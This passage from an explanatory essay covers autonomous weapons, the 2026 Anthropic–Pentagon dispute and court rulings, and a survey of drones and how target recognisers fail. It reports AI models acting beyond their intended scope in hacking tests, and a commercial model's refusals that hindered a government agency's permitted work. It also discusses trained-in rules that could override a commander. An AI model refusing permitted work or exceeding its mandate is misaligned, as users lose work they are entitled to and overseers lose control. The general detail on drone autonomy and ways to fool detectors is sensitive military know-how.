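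The incidents are much weaker evidence of how often a weapon would do this. The tests were about hacking, and the British one ran with the model's cyber safeguards off. People also made mistakes in setting up Anthropic's tests. An officer who told a weapon that a village was a firing range would share the blame for what followed. Hardware limits, such as range and payload, also hold whatever software directs the weapon.

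Wood could accept nearly all of this, having already argued that nobody should use weapons with open-ended programs. The pessimists would also keep them out of service, but they and Wood disagree over what such weapons imply about the Harpy or the anti-tank weapon. Wood seems right on this point, because neither the Harpy nor the anti-tank weapon receives a goal or devises a plan.

### The two uses that Anthropic would not allow

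In early 2026 Anthropic and the American government came into dispute over whether to trust a general-purpose model with a weapon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting and had not treated these terms as a security problem.

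In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Hegseth met the company on 24 February and called its concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. If Anthropic did not agree by five o'clock on 27 February, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

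Anthropic's chief executive refused in public on 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026). He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He called partly autonomous weapons, such as those in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy" and said fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he argued that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He also argued that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgement that professional troops show every day. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

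Unlike the arguments of Article 36 or Shany and Shereshevsky, the argument about reliability would no longer hold if models improved enough. Amodei's case for the other exception, mass surveillance of Americans, was less about reliability. He argued mainly that such surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and that it is legal only to the extent that the law has not caught up with AI.

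On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said it would be designated a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal decision followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the decision, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

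### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and gone beyond the procurement law in question. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.

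Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could do neither, and the government did not rebut it. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin thought this had more to do with the company's statements to the press than with any real fear of sabotage.

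The ruling did not bring Claude back. *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes Michael a week later insisting that the label still applied, which it did under the second law. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 11 September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October.

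On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the reasoning. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company's lack of a remote off switch made little difference, because it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

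Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The act lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so she read the word as meaning something deliberately subversive, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

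The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the rulings differ on the government's motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions, whereas the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

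Axios expected the government to appeal against the California ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the other case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, while the petition was pending, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

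### The developer's purpose and the commander's

The courts had to decide what two procurement laws allow. The lawsuits arose from a disagreement about whose purpose a weapon should serve if a private company makes the model inside it.

Those who side with the commander begin with accountability. Voters can remove a president, and a president can dismiss a general, but neither voters nor soldiers chose Anthropic's directors. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a company cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Supporters of this view also worry that troops may die if equipment that an officer relied on in planning an attack stops working halfway through.

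Michael gave two reasons for the worry. He said that Anthropic's leaders had stated in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. He also said that an Anthropic executive had later questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked this to the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

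The Pentagon also accepts more risk from the technology than Anthropic does. *When the court said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour follows what people intend. A commander can reasonably take such a risk if the alternative is losing to an enemy who moves faster, and commanders take similar risks with other new weapons.

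The developer's side replies that the company never asked to approve operations. It stated two limits in advance, in a contract, and offered to help change suppliers if the Pentagon found them unacceptable. It also had no technical means of enforcing them. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from knowing how these models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" its expertise in operations. Similarly, a parachute maker can refuse to sell parachutes for jumps too low for them to open reliably without taking command of the troops.

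The parachute comparison only partly works for the reliability argument, because the Pentagon can test a model too. If its tests showed that Claude could do the job, Anthropic would need another reason to refuse. The comparison doesn't work for surveillance, where Anthropic's main objection was to the use itself. One can fairly call that objection a company's judgement about policy, although companies are usually free to decline business on such grounds.

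A contract term keeps the model out of a weapon, but the commander then uses something else, so the developer's purpose does not shape the weapon. Training, by contrast, shapes what a model does when the commander isn't there. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests because of choices Anthropic had made for the general public. The refusals got in the way of the agency's work, though nobody had meant them to, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem.

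The same thing could happen on the bridge that the armed robots were holding until dawn. Suppose their developer had trained the model never to fire towards a crowd. The refugees would be safer, but if enemy tanks came up behind them, the robots might let the tanks through, even where the law would have allowed the commander to fire. If the commander knew about this rule, they could plan around it as one more setting, much like the anti-tank weapon's trouble with bulldozers. If the commander didn't know, the robots would be following the developer's purpose when the commander was relying on them to follow a different one.

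Dropping Anthropic does not remove this problem. Whoever trains the replacement model will also shape how it behaves, and a supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" has promised only that it will not object to those uses. Even a model that the Pentagon trained itself might not behave as its trainers intended.

Katsas raised this difficulty at the hearing in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, he said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The judges treated this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic. Anthropic gave a very similar reason for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons.

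## What weapons in use and in development do without a human

Most autonomous weapons in use today run much simpler software than the language models Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over. It usually does one narrow job, such as matching a radar signal or following a shape across a camera image. How closely such a weapon is tied to its user's purpose depends on what a person sets before the attack, what the machine determines from then on, how long it acts alone and whether anyone can stop it. Weapons that newspapers call autonomous differ widely on all these points.

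### Weapons that are decades old

Missile defences act alone for the shortest time. A warship's crew decides when to switch the Phalanx gun to automatic, and programmed rules define what counts as a threat. The gun's radar then searches the sky while its computer checks the speed and course of each object. If an object is heading for the ship fast enough to be a missile, the gun fires until the radar shows it is gone. The gun may stay in automatic for hours, but each engagement lasts seconds, and the crew can switch it off at any time.

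A small change in the design of an anti-radar weapon can leave much more of the targeting to the machine. The American Shrike missile, from the 1960s, homed in on a radar that was already transmitting when the pilot fired. If the enemy crew switched the radar off, the missile lost its target. The Harpy doesn't need a signal at launch because it can circle until one appears. Its maker later added human control in a related weapon, the Harop, which sends video to an operator who can pick the target and abort the attack.

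In its kill-box mode, the British Brimstone missile searches a much smaller space by radar and destroys itself if it finds no vehicles. Nobody can recall it after launch, but the search ends so soon that little on the ground is likely to change.

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA developed and Lockheed Martin makes, has to find its target again with its own sensors because the target moves after launch. The missile flies slower than sound and needs over 20 minutes to cover its published range of more than 370 km. A warship at full speed can travel about 20 km in that time. Wood and colleagues list the LRASM among the weapons that can select specific targets within a group of vessels. The crew chooses the enemy ships to attack, and the missile works out which of the ships it detects is the right one. People can also send it new information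 in flight through a data link.

Under the American definitions, a missile sent against a particular flotilla is semi-autonomous. The same missile, with no change to its hardware, would be autonomous if a navy sent it to search a stretch of sea for any enemy warship.

### Last-mile autonomy

The war in Ukraine has made a more modest kind of autonomy common. Both armies use large numbers of small explosive drones that an operator flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Jammers can drown out the radio link, often just before the drone reaches its target, because it is then low, far from its operator and close to the enemy's equipment. Some drones avoid the problem by trailing a fibre-optic cable. Others carry software that can finish the attack when the link fails:

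1. The operator flies the drone by video towards the enemy and finds a target, such as a lorry.
2. The operator marks the lorry by placing a box around it on the screen.
3. Software on the drone stores the pattern inside the box and looks for it in each new image.
4. A few hundred metres from the lorry, a jammer cuts the link, and the operator's screen goes blank.
5. The drone keeps following the pattern. When the lorry drifts to the left of the image, the drone steers left.
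6. The drone hits the lorry and explodes.

A person chooses a lorry as the target, and a few seconds later software steers the weapon through the last part of its flight. The operator loses only the chance to call off the attack. Someone who wants a human decision on every attack has little reason to object, provided the software keeps the weapon aimed at that lorry.

Ukrainian companies sell this capability as an add-on. TAF Drones offers a "Last Mile module" that the company says also works against moving targets. The American Switchblade 600 works similarly. Just Security describes earlier versions that could pursue a chosen target after losing their link, although operators mostly flew them by hand and gave up control only at the final dive.

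Armies want these modules because they lose so many drones to jamming. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. If so, a unit that used to need five or more drones to hit one lorry may now need one or two. She made the estimate early in the technology's spread, and conditions vary along the front, so it is better evidence of why armies buy the modules than of how well any one model performs. The hardware is also cheap. Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a civilian computer that investigators have found in several Russian weapons, costs a few hundred dollars and can do considerably more than follow a marked lorry.

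### Tracking a target and searching for one

Software that tracks a marked lorry only has to find the same pattern again in an image taken a fraction of a second later. It doesn't need a general description of lorries. Software that searches for lorries does need one, and compares it with everything in the camera's view, including things that nobody has looked at. The operator of a searching drone can therefore say only what kind of vehicle it was looking for, while the operator of a tracking drone can say which vehicle it was sent to destroy.

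The South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile has some ability of the second kind. Reportedly, its AI was trained on more than 800,000 images and can lock on to stationary targets without an operator in an emergency. Wood and colleagues point out that this many images would make less than ten hours of film, and they doubt that it is enough for a weapon that kills people. The comparison is a little unfair, because consecutive frames of a film are almost identical, whereas 800,000 well-chosen pictures could show tanks from every side and in every kind of weather. It is hard to judge the training from the number of images without also knowing what they show.

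Tracking is by far the more common of the two in Ukraine. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until the summer of 2026 both armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had already chosen. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a Ukrainian news agency's overview, reports that AI helps drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

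Some attacks fall in between. In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine smuggled small drones deep into Russia and used them to attack military airfields. According to Just Security, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but each drone could also correct its course after losing the signal, and identify and prioritise targets by itself. So a person had chosen a particular group of parked aircraft, and the software could choose among them. The airfields held little else that it could mistake for a bomber.

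A tracking drone can also start searching for a new target if it loses the one it was given. Suppose the lorry drives behind a barn after the link has failed. The designers could have programmed the drone to crash harmlessly, fly to where it last detected the lorry, or look for another vehicle. With the last option, the drone selects the second target itself, though a human chose the first. Whoever programmed that fallback has more influence over whether the second vehicle is attacked than the operator, who may not know the fallback exists.

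### The drones over Kyiv

Russia's long-range attack drones have made such fallbacks urgent for people in Kyiv. These drones used to fly to fixed coordinates, so the machine did not choose the target. Russia has since improved them in two ways, one that increases human control and one that reduces it.

Better technology can give people more control over a strike. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes long-range drones that carry cameras and form a mesh network, in which each drone can pass on signals for the others. This lets a distant operator see the streets below a drone and guide it to a particular building, though people can use that control to hit civilians as precisely as soldiers.

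The other is to let the drone find its target without a link. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia began developing autonomous guidance for its drones in 2023 and used drones with such guidance against Kyiv on 2 December 2026. Many of Russia's drones and cruise missiles can now navigate without satellites, but only some designs can also find, select and strike a target without an operator. Russia has recently sent dozens of jet-powered drones in daylight, when defenders can see them more easily. Analysts suspect it does this to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

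Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on military technology, says that when Ukrainian jamming disturbs one of these drones, the standard program keeps it looking for a target for as long as it has fuel. Another program makes it strike wherever it is. The Financial Times quoted this explanation, and *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the newspaper's report, repeats it. Beskrestnov also believes that electronic warfare can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them, according to *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026).

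The day after the 2 December attack, a jet-powered drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in a residential part of Kyiv and killed at least four people. It isn't known whether the drone had lost its target or its operators had aimed at the shopping centre. An investigator would need to recover the drone's computer to find out.

If Beskrestnov is right about the second program, nobody chose the specific targets it strikes, but somebody decided that a lost drone should explode over a city instead of flying into a field, and could foresee that it would hit homes. Wood's argument that a weapon carries out the settings people give it applies fully here, and the human decision makes the strike worse. The argument is harder to apply to the first program, because a drone that resumes its search may end up several kilometres from anything its operators considered.

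### Full mission autonomy

All the weapons described so far receive a target or a description of one, not a broad goal. Most of the serious development of full mission autonomy is in air combat, where armed forces want uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed ones. Wood and colleagues give Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat and the Turkish Kizilelma as examples. Designers generally intend such aircraft to act as "wingmen" under a human pilot's direction rather than to fly missions alone.

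In a test in late 2025, a Kizilelma shot down a jet-powered target drone with an air-to-air missile, and an MQ-28 did the same over Australia a few days later. The MQ-28 got its target data from a crewed fighter and fired after the crew of a radar aircraft had authorised the shot. The testers had sent up both targets to be destroyed, so the tests showed that an uncrewed jet can complete an interception, but not that it can identify an enemy on its own.

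In May and June 2025, the German company Helsing's Centaur software flew a Gripen E, a Swedish fighter, in practice engagements, including one against another Gripen flown by a pilot. Developers had trained the software by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in simulation and keeps those that earn a high score. Helsing says the software can gain decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. A pilot on board supervised throughout, and the software signalled when the pilot should fire instead of launching a missile itself.

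Centaur made many decisions itself, such as when to turn and how close to get, but they were all about how to beat an opponent that people had already identified, in empty airspace over the sea. A fighter pilot's skill consists largely of such decisions, and armies have always left them to subordinates, so they fit well with the mission command that Hepworth and colleagues favour. The trial didn't require the software to tell an enemy from an airliner or to judge whether a fight was worth starting.

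Air forces may also find it hard to keep a supervising pilot in practice. Wood and colleagues warn that a commander who directs more and more capable aircraft will have more to follow than one person can manage, and that others may come to see the commander as a bottleneck. An air force could then keep the same formal approval process, but each approval would take a second or two and mean less.

### Swarms

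A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with one another, for instance by dividing up targets, so that one person can direct many of them. Swarms have been demonstrated since at least 2016, when US Navy jets released 103 small unarmed Perdix drones over California and the drones kept formation without individual pilots. Anduril offers software that lets its Altius drones recognise targets and hunt in teams under a single operator, though in practice the operator reportedly still approves each strike.

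Combat use has been on a much smaller scale. By September 2025, Ukrainian units had reportedly used software from the company Swarmer in more than a hundred operations, typically with three drones. One scouted the route, and the others coordinated with each other when to drop their bombs on a position that soldiers had chosen. People still decided whether to attack. Wood and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that AI-enabled swarms "may not be far over the horizon". That is too cautious for small groups like these but reasonable for large ones.

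Newspapers often use "swarm" for any group of drones that arrive together, whether or not the drones coordinate. Six drones that emit no radio signals cannot easily tell one another what they are attacking, so they may all dive at the same lorry. An enemy can jam a link between drones, so designers must decide what a drone should do if it loses contact with the others. An officer planning an attack by drones that coordinate also has to predict the group's behaviour, which can be harder than predicting what each drone would do alone.

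### Reported attacks on people without a human decision

Of the three reports that have received most of the attention, the oldest is about Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Libyan government forces had used several kinds of drone, including the Turkish Kargu-2, to pursue retreating fighters and supply convoys the year before. According to the panel, the Kargu-2 was programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. STM, the manufacturer, disputes that the drone was fully autonomous and states that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. The panel didn't identify any strike that a Kargu-2 had made by itself, or anyone killed in one. Its report is some evidence of what the drone could do, but not evidence that it killed anyone without a human decision.

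According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukrainian forces tested ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. In what the report calls "Terminator mode", the drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked. The claim became public on 10 June 2026 and comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes him as saying of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", and puts the dead at two or more Russian soldiers.

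The only source for the deaths is one man whose business is making drones, although Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats them as established. Ukraine has not confirmed the test. Officially, it fields no weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement, and Small Wars Journal reports that it also prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That prohibition is hard to reconcile with the last-mile modules Ukrainian companies openly sell, so the official position is not a reliable guide to practice either. In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, said that Ukraine was testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently.

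If the test took place as Kokhanovskyy describes it, people had decided that everyone in the area should die, and the drones chose only whom to hit first. In that respect it resembled an artillery barrage on a trench, but the drones looked for people instead of hitting a set location, so a soldier who climbed out with raised hands would presumably have been easier for them to find.

The third case has the best evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had sent the drone towards the station, and that it then used AI to select a target during the last stretch of its flight. Its developers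 had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached a tank.

Ukrainian investigators give several reasons for thinking that no human was flying the drone. The drones in these attacks had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. The investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside such drones. The computers' unencrypted memory held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to navigate, and code showing which kinds of object it should attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its products.

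The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but they don't show that it chose its target, since a cruise missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without a link. The code is more important evidence, but the public knows about it only through Ukrainian officials, who represent one side in the war. Reporters photographed wreckage from two other drones but published no photographs of wreckage from the one that killed the three people. The officials' explanation is still the most plausible, because Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack and says that Russia had been testing such drones on the city since May.

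Bondar called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system. Headlines went further, such as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). But a person had picked the petrol station, and the drone picked a tank within it. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have blown up a propane tank at a city petrol station, which could easily have killed more people. A person therefore made the decision that put civilians in danger. The autonomy removed any chance for someone to see the three people, or the building in the way, and turn the drone aside.

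A fourth weapon, the Russian V2U, may do the most without a human. Ukrainian intelligence reported its use from February 2025, but according to The Insider, nobody had reported a death from Russia's tests of independent targeting before the one in Zaporizhzhia. Drones with no link to an operator leave no operator's log or video, so such deaths could have gone unnoticed. Investigators' best evidence may be a drone that fails to explode and lands intact with a readable memory, as some did in Zaporizhzhia.

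### Plans for wider use

The United States, like Ukraine and Russia, is preparing to use more of these weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reports that a July order had already created a single manager for uncrewed systems. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027.

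Setting up a command of this kind requires legislation. The memo anticipates consultation with Congress by the end of December 2026, but it also says that if no law follows, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon may therefore be able to start much of the work without a new law.

The command's name suggests a larger change in who chooses targets than its approved mission does, which is to build and sustain cheap "unmanned" equipment in large numbers. An uncrewed aircraft may still have a pilot on the ground who controls everything it does. Just Security reads the Pentagon's current rules as not authorising any fully autonomous offensive weapon, and knows of no report that the United States has deployed one. Some projects could eventually produce such weapons, including Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis. Growing numbers of drones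 may also lead to more autonomy, because a force with a hundred thousand of them will struggle to find an operator for each.

Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, announced an "Army of Robots" in September 2026, two months after leaving office. Farrell's *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (2026) describes it as a network of investment, research and production that would replace people on the battlefield, and notes that Fedorov presented it with an AI-generated video of hypothetical robots. Foreign money and expertise are already involved. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) names Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt, as one of the main suppliers of AI to the Ukrainian front.

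Ground robots have so far done less dramatic work. In October 2026 a Ukrainian unit near Kharkiv carried out its first autonomous supply mission, in which a robot drove 19 km by itself, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). The robot is closer to the ambulance in the story by Hepworth and colleagues than to a weapon, and it had to follow a road but did not have to choose a target.

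### From least to most autonomous

The table orders the main examples by how much each leaves to the machine after the last human decision. The order is not chronological, since the Harpy, from the early 1990s, leaves more to the machine than most of the AI-enabled drones now at the front.

| Weapon | What people set | What the machine settles | Time alone | Can people stop it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
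| Small drone with last-mile tracking | The particular target | Steering | Seconds | Not after the link fails | Fielded at scale |
| MQ-28 | The task, and approval to fire | Flying and positioning | Part of a flight | Yes, by radio link | Tested |
| Centaur on a Gripen E | The opponent | Manoeuvres and when to recommend a shot | One practice fight | Yes, by the pilot aboard | Tested |
| LRASM | A ship or group of ships | Which detected ship is the right one | Over 20 minutes at long range | People can update it while the data link works | Fielded |
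| Phalanx | When to switch to automatic, and what counts as a threat | Which object to shoot at, and when | Seconds for each engagement | Yes, though with little time | Fielded |
| Molniya with AI targeting | A place, such as a petrol station | The object to hit there | The whole flight | No, it has no antenna | Tested in attacks on a city |
| Brimstone in kill-box mode | A type of vehicle and a small area | Which vehicle to hit | A short flight | No | Fielded |
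| Harpy | A list of radar signals and an area | Which radar to hit, and when | Up to nine hours for the newer version | Not designed for it | Fielded |
| V2U | Not publicly known in detail | Reportedly everything from search to strike | Not publicly known | Reportedly works without a link | Fielded, according to Ukrainian intelligence |
| Ten drones at Chasiv Yar | An area | Which people to attack | Not publicly known | No, the drones cut the link | Tested, according to one developer |
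| Armed drones that plan from a spoken goal | A purpose and limits | The plan, the targets and the timing | As long as the mission lasts | Depends on the link | Proposed |

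## How closely a weapon's behaviour follows what it was set to do

How much a weapon settles for itself is a poor guide to how often it hits the wrong thing. A drone with last-mile tracking only has to follow the lorry its operator marked, yet it may lose that lorry in smoke and follow another. A Harpy settles far more and may still hit nothing but enemy radars. To judge whether strikes carry out their users' purposes, one needs to know how often they go wrong and also why. There are three main reasons:

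- The machine misperceives. Sunlight glints off a greenhouse, and the software reports a tank.
- The settings fail to express what the user wanted. An officer who wants to destroy tanks sends a weapon that looks for anything loud, heavy and the right shape, and it finds a bulldozer. Its sensors measured the bulldozer correctly.
- The world changes after launch. The weapon finds a real enemy radar, but a family has taken shelter beside it since the officer last saw a picture of the place.

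A better camera would save the greenhouse. It would not save the bulldozer unless someone also rewrote the target description, or protect the family unless the weapon was instructed to look for people.

When software learns to recognise targets from pictures, misperception is hard to distinguish from bad settings, because nobody writes down what the software should count as a tank. If it attacks a combine harvester, it may have misread the image, or its developers may have trained it to count combines as tanks. Either way, the officer selected only the label "tank" and could not tell from it what the software would attack.

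### How software recognises a tank

Image recognition of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. Developers collect pictures, and people draw a box around each vehicle and label it.
2. A neural network, which is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, guesses the boxes and labels.
3. A training program compares the guesses with the right answers and nudges the numbers so that the next guesses come a little closer. It repeats this many thousands of times.
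4. On the drone, the finished network takes in camera images and puts out boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1.
5. The weapon attacks if the label is on its target list and the score is above a threshold that people have set.

The score reflects how closely the image resembles what the network learned to label as a tank. It may be close to the real probability that the image shows a tank when conditions are like those in the training pictures, but there is no guarantee of this in other conditions.

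The network learns whatever separated tanks from other things in its training pictures, which may have little to do with tanks. Suppose nearly all the tanks were on sand at a test range and nearly all the tractors were in green fields. The network could score well on these pictures by using the ground as a clue, but it would then do badly with tanks in a green field. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, call such clues "visual shortcuts" and say they cause part of the trouble detectors have with new lighting, weather and cover.

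The number of training images is less informative than their variety. Wood and colleagues calculate that the 800,000 images used to train South Korea's Cheongeom missile would make 9.25 hours of video at 24 frames a second, but they grant that the developers probably chose the images carefully.

### Tests in snow, rain and camouflage

Stein and colleagues, most of whom work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested how camouflage affects a detector. They took a general-purpose detector, trained it further on 360 pictures of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle, and then tried it on 303 real photographs of vehicles under branches, netting or multispectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Its performance fell substantially, although most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground in which a person could plainly see a vehicle. The detector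 mainly had trouble telling one type of vehicle from another.

In one study, using generative AI to paint camouflage onto the training pictures restored much of the performance that a detector lost to camouflage. Average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms, increased by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, but by only 4.4 for multispectral camouflage. The method requires developers to know roughly what the enemy's camouflage will look like, and the enemy can change it.

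Researchers from eight European companies and institutes tested whether an army could use detectors that had not been trained on military images. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran publicly available detectors on new footage of tanks, other vehicles and people, filmed in snowy Norway and rainy France. The best detector approached an average precision of 30 out of 100. This score also penalises badly fitting boxes and missed objects, so it does not mean that the detector was wrong 70 per cent of the time. The test was lenient in one respect, because no detector had to tell a target from a civilian. A tank, a van and a family car all counted as "vehicle". The researchers concluded that training on military footage is still crucial.

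They also found small objects seen from the air the hardest, which is a problem for drones. But all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so differences in place and weather may account for some of the gap between the two views.

Some detectors cope with new conditions better than others. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of software that spots landmines from drones and ground robots, every detector lost accuracy in conditions it had not trained on. The most robust fell only from 0.880 to 0.799 on a scale from 0 to 1, while several that had scored as well in familiar conditions fell much further. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) improved detection of vehicles from the air by 4 to 23 per cent, using AI-generated images that resembled the new area. An army that knows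 where it will fight can prepare its detectors for that area, much as the officer prepares by studying D-14.

An enemy will also try to cause errors. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes patterns designed to hide vehicles from software, which worked on some vehicles in trials with projectors and 3D-printed models. Decoys instead make a harmless object look like a target. An inflatable tank with a heater and a loudspeaker inside could match what every sensor on an anti-tank weapon is set to detect. The weapon would then follow its settings exactly and be wasted on a decoy. Armies have little reason to publish how well their weapons cope with decoys, since the enemy would read the results too.

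Most combat figures concern jamming. Bondar's estimate for drones with autonomous navigation counts how many reach their targets, so a drone that reaches the lorry its operator marked counts as a success even if the lorry was civilian.

### Ten tanks and five hundred farm vehicles

Even an accurate recogniser can produce mostly wrong strikes if wrong targets greatly outnumber right ones. In an invented example, the officer's anti-tank weapons recognise 95 per cent of the tanks they find and mistake 2 per cent of farm vehicles for tanks. During a working day, the area contains 10 tanks and 500 farm vehicles. If the officer sends enough weapons to attack everything that matches, they will attack about 9.5 tanks and 10 farm vehicles, so just over half the strikes will be on farm vehicles.

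Only 20 farm vehicles are around at night, so the same weapons will attack an average of 0.4 vehicles per night, or two every five nights. The table shows some variations.

| Situation | Tanks attacked | Farm vehicles attacked | Share of strikes that hit tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, 500 farm vehicles | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| Day, with a sensor that makes half as many false alarms | 9.5 | 5 | 66% |
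| Day, two independent sensors that must agree | 9.0 | 0.2 | 98% |
| Night, 20 farm vehicles | 9.5 | 0.4 | 96% |
| Night, but 200 farm vehicles are out for the harvest | 9.5 | 4 | 70% |
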